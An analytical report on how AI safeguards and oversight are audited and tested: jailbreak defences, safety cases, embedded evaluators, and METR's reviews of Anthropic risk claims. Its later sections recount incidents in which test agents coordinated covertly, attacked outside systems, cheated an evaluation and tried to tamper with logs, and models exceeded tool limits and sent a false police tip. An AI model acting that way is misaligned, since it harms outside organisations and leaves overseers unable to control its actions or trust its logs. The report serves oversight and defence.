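Even a test of operation can be weak if the sample is small. An auditor might pick 25 days at random and find the filter working on all of them. At the 95% level, the filter could still have been off on 39 days of the year. For software, the auditor can often do better by comparing complete logs. If the assistant sent 1.5 million answers and the filter recorded 1.47 million decisions, then 30,000 answers went out unchecked, and the auditor can use the logs to find when they were sent.

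How much operating effectiveness proves depends on the control objective. If the objective is "the filter checks every answer", a filter can pass without detecting anything. If it is "loan advice reaches customers in fewer than one conversation per 1,000", the auditor has to measure how often the failure occurs, so one test covers both the third and fourth claims. The second kind of objective costs more to audit, which is probably why the first is so common.

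### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's processes for managing AI. Dhiman counts 38 controls in the standard's annex, grouped under nine control objectives. The organisation must assess its risks, and also a system's impact on people and society where that impact could be serious. An accredited body audits the organisation. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

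The auditors examine whether the organisation has the required processes and follows them. They might ask to see the risk assessment for the assistant, the name of its owner, and what the bank did after its last internal audit. This gives useful evidence for the first three claims, at least about procedures. The yearly visits also make it harder for a company to write a procedure and forget about it.

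Certifying a management system doesn't measure the model's behaviour. Dhiman explains that even the definition of an unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or the law. A company could therefore earn a certificate with a filter that misses half of all loan advice, provided the company assessed that risk and dealt with it by its own procedures. A good management system should make the company more likely to discover and fix such a filter, but the certificate doesn't show that the company has done so.

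A certificate also covers only the part of the organisation within its stated scope. Before relying on one, the bank should check that the scope includes the product it is buying, ask which of the 38 controls the supplier left out, and request the filter's test results separately.

### How to test a safeguard

A useful test begins with a stated threat. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen. A tester could use these categories to write a threat such as "An anonymous user wants dangerous instructions, can send 200 messages, and doesn't know the filter's rules." A filter that stops this user may not stop someone who can practise on a copy of it.

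The tester then needs to run the same attacks without the safeguard as a baseline. If 4% of attacks succeed against the protected model, the safeguard may be excellent, or the attacks may be so weak that only 4% would have succeeded without it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks both with and without its safety mitigations.

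Next, the attacks have to adapt to the safeguard. Old attacks are easy to rerun, but a developer may have built the safeguard to stop exactly those. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

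The tester also has to count false refusals, the harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. A filter that blocks everything never misses an attack. In the bank's pilot, the filter wrongly flags 198 of the 9,880 harmless conversations, or 2%. That looks small, but here is what it means in a month:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations with loan advice | 612 | 108 |
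| Harmless conversations | 1,188 | 58,092 |

Two out of three blocks are mistakes because harmless conversations are much more common. If staff have to handle all 1,800 blocks, someone will soon suggest making the filter less strict. That would reduce false refusals but let more loan advice through, so the miss rate and the false refusal rate have to come from the same setting of the same filter. If a supplier reports the miss rate at a strict setting and the refusal rate at a lenient one, the filter can't achieve both rates at once.

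Finally, the tester repeats the tests when the model, the filter or its settings change. An unchanged filter is also worth retesting, because attackers share what they learn.

### A safeguard study with the numbers filled in

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, is one of the most complete published examples. The classifiers filter a model's input and output. The researchers trained them on examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers were meant to stop a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to answer most dangerous questions of a certain kind. Such a technique is particularly worrying because someone can use it for every step of a long project and share it with others.

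The researchers first invited people to attack a prototype. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype wasn't practical as a product because it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

The researchers then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks, with these results:

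| Measure | Without the classifiers | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing needed to run the model | Baseline | 23.7% more |

Measured against the baseline in the first row, about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked still did (4.4/86). The refusal sample was 5,000 conversations, so the increase is about 19 conversations, which could be chance.

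In February 2025, Anthropic put a protected model online and invited the public to break it. Over about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with it. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Stopping 95% of attacks is a very good result for everyday misuse, but for weapons it matters more that someone found a successful technique within days, because a single technique can spread.

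The prototype went 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, but the 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from the lighter version. Citing both results as if they described one safeguard would be misleading, because neither version had been shown to both withstand months of human attempts and add so few refusals.

A second generation followed in January 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues explain that the earlier system examined answers without the questions, so attackers could get harmful material past it by making the answer look innocent on its own. The new system examines the question and answer together. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and, according to Anthropic, required about 1% more computing. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

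This is strong evidence for the fourth claim, but only for one kind of threat and the versions tested. It comes from the company that makes the filters, though many of the attackers were outsiders with a financial reason to succeed. It doesn't show that the filters covered every product on every day, which would have to be checked in logs, and it isn't relevant to false court cases or wrong bank fees.

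### Why two filters may be little better than one

Companies often defend a weak control by pointing to the others around it. Take two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, where an attack succeeds only if both miss it. The chance of that is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the filters fail independently, the second still misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, so 1% of all attacks get past both. If the filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. If each filter catches everything the other misses, none get through.

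Two filters built from the same model, or trained on the same examples, will probably share blind spots. Attackers make this worse because they look for inputs that pass both. A bank that uses both filters can measure the overlap by running them on the same 1,000 attacks. Suppose each filter misses 100 and both miss 60 of the same attacks. If the misses were independent, both would miss only about ten. The combined miss rate is therefore 6% instead of 1%, and someone who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 18% at the lower rate.

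It also matters how a company connects the filters. In a cascade, a cheap filter checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a better one, which makes the decision. An attack then succeeds if *either* filter misses it. With two independent 10% miss rates, that happens

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

of the time, which is worse than with one filter. A cascade has the opposite advantage, since a harmless request gets blocked only if both filters make a mistake. Its first stage should therefore be very suspicious, which is affordable because a flag leads only to a second look. Anthropic's 2026 system uses a cascade of this kind. "We have two layers of protection" could describe either arrangement, and a buyer needs to know which.

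### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Industries such as nuclear power and rail used safety cases long before AI developers did. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. A reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails, which is hard to do with a long list of controls.

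*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first kind gets weaker as models improve, so developers of the most capable models increasingly have to rely on the others.

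Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI shows what the smaller claims can look like. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether:

1. training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
2. strong tests and red-teaming fail to bring out subversion;
3. models have not attempted it during use inside the company;
4. the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

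The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of observed subversion attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. A well-written safety case should make this dependence obvious, whereas a checklist with four ticks would hide it.

The main objection is that the claims may lack solid evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests for it. Her objection applies much less to the bank's filter, where staff can read the answers and count the failures. For loss of control, a safety case may for now be most useful for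 identifying what nobody knows how to measure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside testing used to happen shortly before release, on a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company runs it. A tester who receives only the model can't check these procedures, and so may learn something about the fourth of the five claims but nothing about the third.

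Two companies gave independent evaluators internal access in 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

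OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them |
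| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports | OpenAI can request redactions; statements by employees need its confirmation or independent proof |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings as the work progresses | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
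| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Independent publication, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay | The first phase covers that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Its own report | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI decides on any further access |

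OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

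The terms are still better than OpenAI's earlier ones. In 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its sample contract required written approval before any disclosure. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the limits in the table, and will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted report, including any results on unreleased models that the public can't see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

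Payment can also threaten an evaluator's independence. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment of AI-driven research there, but used free access to Anthropic's models. It also reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews. That is enough to examine a few questions closely, but far too little to check every control in a large company.

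Redaction limited what METR could publish more than the terms might suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

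A committee of the British House of Commons then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the full report because the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

The secrecy is reasonable, since a report that helped competitors build stronger models faster could itself increase the risk. But it means outsiders must trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a favourable answer, but it still falls short of a result that anyone can reproduce. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that evaluators' inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights.

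Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Both programmes currently exist because the companies agreed to them.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, extends outside checks to more companies. Anthropic says the relevant pledge is to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published by Reuters on 3 December, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

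With these dates, the companies may have auditors for at least a month before there is a common standard to audit them against. Each auditor could start with the company's own policies, but then a company with undemanding policies would have the easiest audit. There also appear to be no public terms yet for what the auditors may inspect or publish.

The wording of the standards will probably matter more than the number of auditors. If a standard says "the company monitors its agents", companies would likely respond with evidence for the first three claims, such as a policy, a working monitor and six months of logs. Evidence for the fourth would require a standard something like "the monitor detects at least 90% of planted violations, in tests by people who did not build it". The pledge's phrase "auditors or evaluators" blurs the difference between checking records and testing the monitor.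 An accounting firm may be very good at checking logs but unable to design such a test, and a small research group may have the opposite strengths.

### Evidence from applications in use

None of this directly helps the bank, which can't expect METR to send staff to work in its offices. A pilot in Singapore is closer to the bank's situation. In the *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media and technology regulator paired 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms.

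The participants found that deciding what to test took a lot of the effort. General benchmarks seldom matched the failures that mattered in a given application, and the organisations often lacked suitable test data, so they had to create it. The bank would have to write its own questions about lost cards and overdraft fees, including confused or half-finished ones like those real customers type.

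The pilot also recommended testing the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. For example, the bank's assistant might retrieve an outdated rule and quote it accurately. A tester who reads only the answer may miss the error, or may notice it and blame the model when the fault is in the document store.

Many testers used language models to mark the answers, since people are slow and expensive. The pilot's advice was to do this carefully and compare the results with human judgements. If a marking model catches only 80% of serious errors and reports one per 1,000 conversations, the true rate is about 1.25 per 1,000, assuming no false alarms. Checking a few hundred random conversations wouldn't reveal that the model misses errors, because most samples of that size would contain no serious errors. Testing the model on planted errors, as the hospital did with its nurses, would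 work better.

The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test real applications, and it gives deployers a realistic idea of the work involved. It did not compare harm to customers before and after the organisations added controls, so it offers little evidence of how much those controls helped. Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

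## What outside reviews and incidents show about the gap

Few outsiders have been able to compare what an AI company writes about its controls with how those controls perform. The best evidence comes from reviewers who read confidential material and from incidents serious enough that a company had to investigate and explain them. Scores based on public documents cover many more companies, but they reflect only what each company chose to publish.

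### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July. The report begins with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to cause harm unnoticed, and that known misalignment has a low expected harm. It considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. It is more cautious about its safeguards, which it thinks would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment. Safeguards would matter most against the unknown, general kind,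 but Anthropic calls them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims.

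So the remaining risk may have been acceptable mostly because the models couldn't do enough damage, whether or not the controls worked. Like any safety case based on inability, this one gets weaker as models improve. The chance of a catastrophe is

P(model tries) × P(able, if it tries) × P(nothing stops it, if able)

If these were, for illustration, 5%, 1% and 50%, the result would be 0.025%, or one in 4,000. If a later model could cause the catastrophe half the time, the second figure would rise to 50% and the result to 1.25%, or one in 80. The risk would be 50 times higher with equally good safeguards.

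Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is probably the more serious criticism, because a method that would result in a "low" rating either way provides no evidence that the risk is low.

METR read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. After reading them, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A similar but smaller problem had arisen in April with Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after the date on the update, the company corrected it to make clear that red-teamers had tested one key component of the monitoring system rather than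 the full system. The difference matters because the full system can fail even if a component works, for example when the component flags every bad action but nobody reads the alerts.

METR describes its October review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, before Anthropic gave METR wider access, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Its feedback on a draft led METR to make minor changes to the wording and method but none to the conclusions.

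Anthropic had also conceded some of the weaknesses in advance. It listed as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about how much confidence the evidence justifies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise summarised the review as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

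### Other reviews with inside access

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

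To see how much such faults matter, suppose nine employees say a model can't do their job and a tenth doesn't reply. The nine answers are compatible, at the 95% level, with up to 28% of all staff disagreeing. Counting the tenth person as agreeing with the nine lowers that only to 26%. The small sample is therefore a much bigger problem than the miscounted reply, unless the tenth person would have said the model can do the job.

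METR also pointed out that the argument left out the possibility that AI would substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on a separate report about the risk of sabotage by the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR examined automated research again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), using the August report and extensive confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt extra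 caution before the danger arrives, so it is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

| What METR reviewed | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Several supporting claims were weak |
| Automated research, February report | Agreed that the risk was very low | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
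| Misalignment, August report | Best guess: agreed that the risk was low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, August report | Agreed that the risk was low | The models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold |

METR wrote all four reviews, so they aren't independent confirmations, and the models' limited abilities may explain much of the agreement. But METR's criticisms are credible partly because it accepted Anthropic's conclusions, which a reviewer who wanted to embarrass the company would probably not have done.

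### What scores of public documents measure

Most outsiders have to work from published documents. Barrett and colleagues tested the Berkeley profile retrospectively by applying draft guidance to models that companies had already released. They repeated the test on newer models for the January 2025 version, according to the profile. Such a test can reveal guidance that is unclear or impossible to follow, and steps about which a developer has published nothing. It can't show that the profile makes models safer, because it doesn't compare developers who followed the profile with similar developers who didn't.

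In a similar study, researchers working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to the third draft of the EU Code (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*). For most of the safety and security measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is good evidence that the Code takes account of what companies do. However, the researchers did not intend the mapping to indicate legal compliance, and a company can write about a measure without carrying it out.

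*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

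The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more than frameworks. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five were in the D range. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which concerns companies' plans for controlling much more capable systems.

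These scores mostly measure whether a company has written down a sensible practice, published enough about it and committed to it. This is useful because nobody can hold a company to a risk limit it hasn't stated. But suppose two companies each run 1,000 tests in environments that are supposed to be offline. The first has a detailed isolation policy and leaves 20 environments connected to the internet. The second has no written policy and leaves two connected. Anyone who read only the companies' documents would score the first one higher.

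The two companies with the highest grades in the December index both had serious isolation failures in 2026, within eight months of the index. Companies that disclose more get better grades and are also more likely to tell the public when something goes wrong, so these failures don't show that good grades predict accidents. A company with a D may have had worse incidents that it hasn't made public or hasn't noticed.

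### OpenAI's isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. It relied on isolation as the control. Each agent ran in its own sandbox and wasn't supposed to communicate with the others.

About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and METR found that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering should particularly worry auditors, who rely on logs.

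Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation, according to the copy of METR's account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That was enough time to establish what the agents did, but not to examine every control that might have stopped them.

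OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, so its monitoring failed to end the activity for days. Some related behaviour took longer to become public. In mid-September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) noted that many other cases had emerged over the previous two weeks. In one, OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate, and in another they had attacked a software repository.

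On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training ran without live internet access, its strongest models continually tested the containment, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That system would help only after somebody had noticed a problem and given the order, so if that takes four days, stopping within 35 seconds is hardly better than stopping within an hour.

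### Anthropic's tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network.

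Anthropic relied on the test environment having no internet access, and the models' instructions stated it had none. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment online. Under the bank's filter, this control failed at the second of the five claims because it was described but not in place. Someone could have found the connection by trying to open a web page from inside the environment.

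The search also missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, when it was assembling records to share with METR and discovered a set of tests that it had wrongly left out of the search. Detection might have taken longer if METR had not been due to receive the records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

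Finding the four known cases is reassuring but a weak test of the search. A search that independently detected each such incident half the time would still find all four about one time in 16. Its designers also knew what those four looked like. Planting artificial incidents, as the hospital did with false summaries, would be a better test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a related problem on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately enabled and the model's usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent.

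With the internet connection open and the safeguards off, AISI depended heavily on the model to stay within bounds. AISI now leaves internet access off by default in these tests. The 21% figure doesn't apply to the model that customers use, which has the safeguards, but it is a useful estimate of what can happen when a system relies on a single control.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests and some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In theory, this is a much better control than a search months later. Its value depends on how many attempts it catches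 and how many harmless tasks it interrupts, the same two rates the bank had to measure for its filter.

### Actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases, from evaluations and from its staff's own use of Claude. The controls in these cases were limits on what the model could do online, such as restrictions in its web-fetching tool, and the model's own judgement about when to stop. None of the cases involved a supposedly offline environment.

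Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

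In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But detecting and reporting it took two months, which the police called "unacceptable". That is too long for a control that has to prevent quick harm. If the tip had named a real person and an officer had believed it, a correction in September would have come too late.

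Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access should prevent a repeat in tests, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because customers use Claude online. Anthropic could test Claude on copies of websites instead, though a model might notice the difference.

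### Where a control held

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company ran automated monitors over records of recent internal tests of unreleased models. In tests that used its own sandbox software, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something it wasn't supposed to. It did find faulty settings that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

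This is evidence that a control performed as stated, and it fits the July incidents, which all happened in environments built by a partner. The evidence would be stronger with a count of how often models tried to get out. If they tried 1,000 times and failed every time, the sandbox is probably very good. If they hardly ever tried, the result is better evidence about the models than about the sandbox. Anthropic also did the checking itself, with automated monitors that could miss a breach.

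The best-measured success is still the filters against dangerous requests described in the previous section. Those filters and the sandbox each have a definite boundary, so a tester can recognise a failure. It is much harder to say what would count as a failure of alignment training before a model does something harmful.

### Explanations for the gap

Immature measurement is the explanation that best fits METR's reviews, and better access doesn't fully solve it. After assessing AI-driven research at Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. But immature measurement can't explain the July break-ins, because engineers have known for decades how to check whether a computer is connected to the internet.

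When models change quickly, measurements of them go out of date sooner. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 97 and 113 days after the date the assessment applied to. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for a period of months. This is a particular problem for the argument from limited capabilities, since capabilities change fastest. But fast change doesn't explain why isolation failed with Claude Opus 4.6 in January and again with other models, because the faulty arrangement had stayed much the same. More capable models only made it more dangerous.

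The amount of work involved explains some of Anthropic's choices better than others. At one minute each, reading 481 million records would take one person about 4,000 working years, so it was reasonable to use a model. Even the 9.2 million flagged records would have taken 77 years. But checking a test environment's internet connection before each set of tests takes little work. Anthropic also completed the larger search within weeks once it had a reason to, which suggests that the workload wasn't the main obstacle earlier.

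Secrecy clearly affected what the public knew about Anthropic's monitoring, though the degree of secrecy varies a good deal. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's autumn assessment. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

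Openness helped to uncover the break-ins, though secrecy did not cause them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and it found the January case because it was preparing to share records with METR. Both discoveries came from outside pressure, not routine monitoring. Companies that neither disclose incidents nor share records with outsiders may well have similar cases they haven't found.

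Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on incentives and organisation. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI didn't take adequate precautions. Many people in AI safety saw the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, whereas security specialists saw it as a failure to follow basic practice. Kapoor and Narayanan think companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them, but they accept that control will get harder as agents improve. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

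The July cases support much of this, because isolation would have protected the outside organisations whatever the models' aims were. The October cases support it less, because a company can't isolate an agent that its customers use to fill in web forms, so the agent's own judgement has to be part of the protection. Anthropic seems to have had difficulty with this distinction too. Mowshowitz relays a criticism that the company, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, described its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

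The timing also fits weak incentives. Both companies slowed some training after the incidents, to their own disadvantage, but neither had made sure beforehand that its test environments were sealed. But weak incentives don't explain everything, because a company has plenty of reasons to avoid hacking strangers by accident. For Anthropic and Irregular, the simpler explanation may be that each assumed the other had dealt with the connection. Profiles already contain the remedy, which is to make a named person responsible and have that person check.

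Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to test their isolation before running agents in it.
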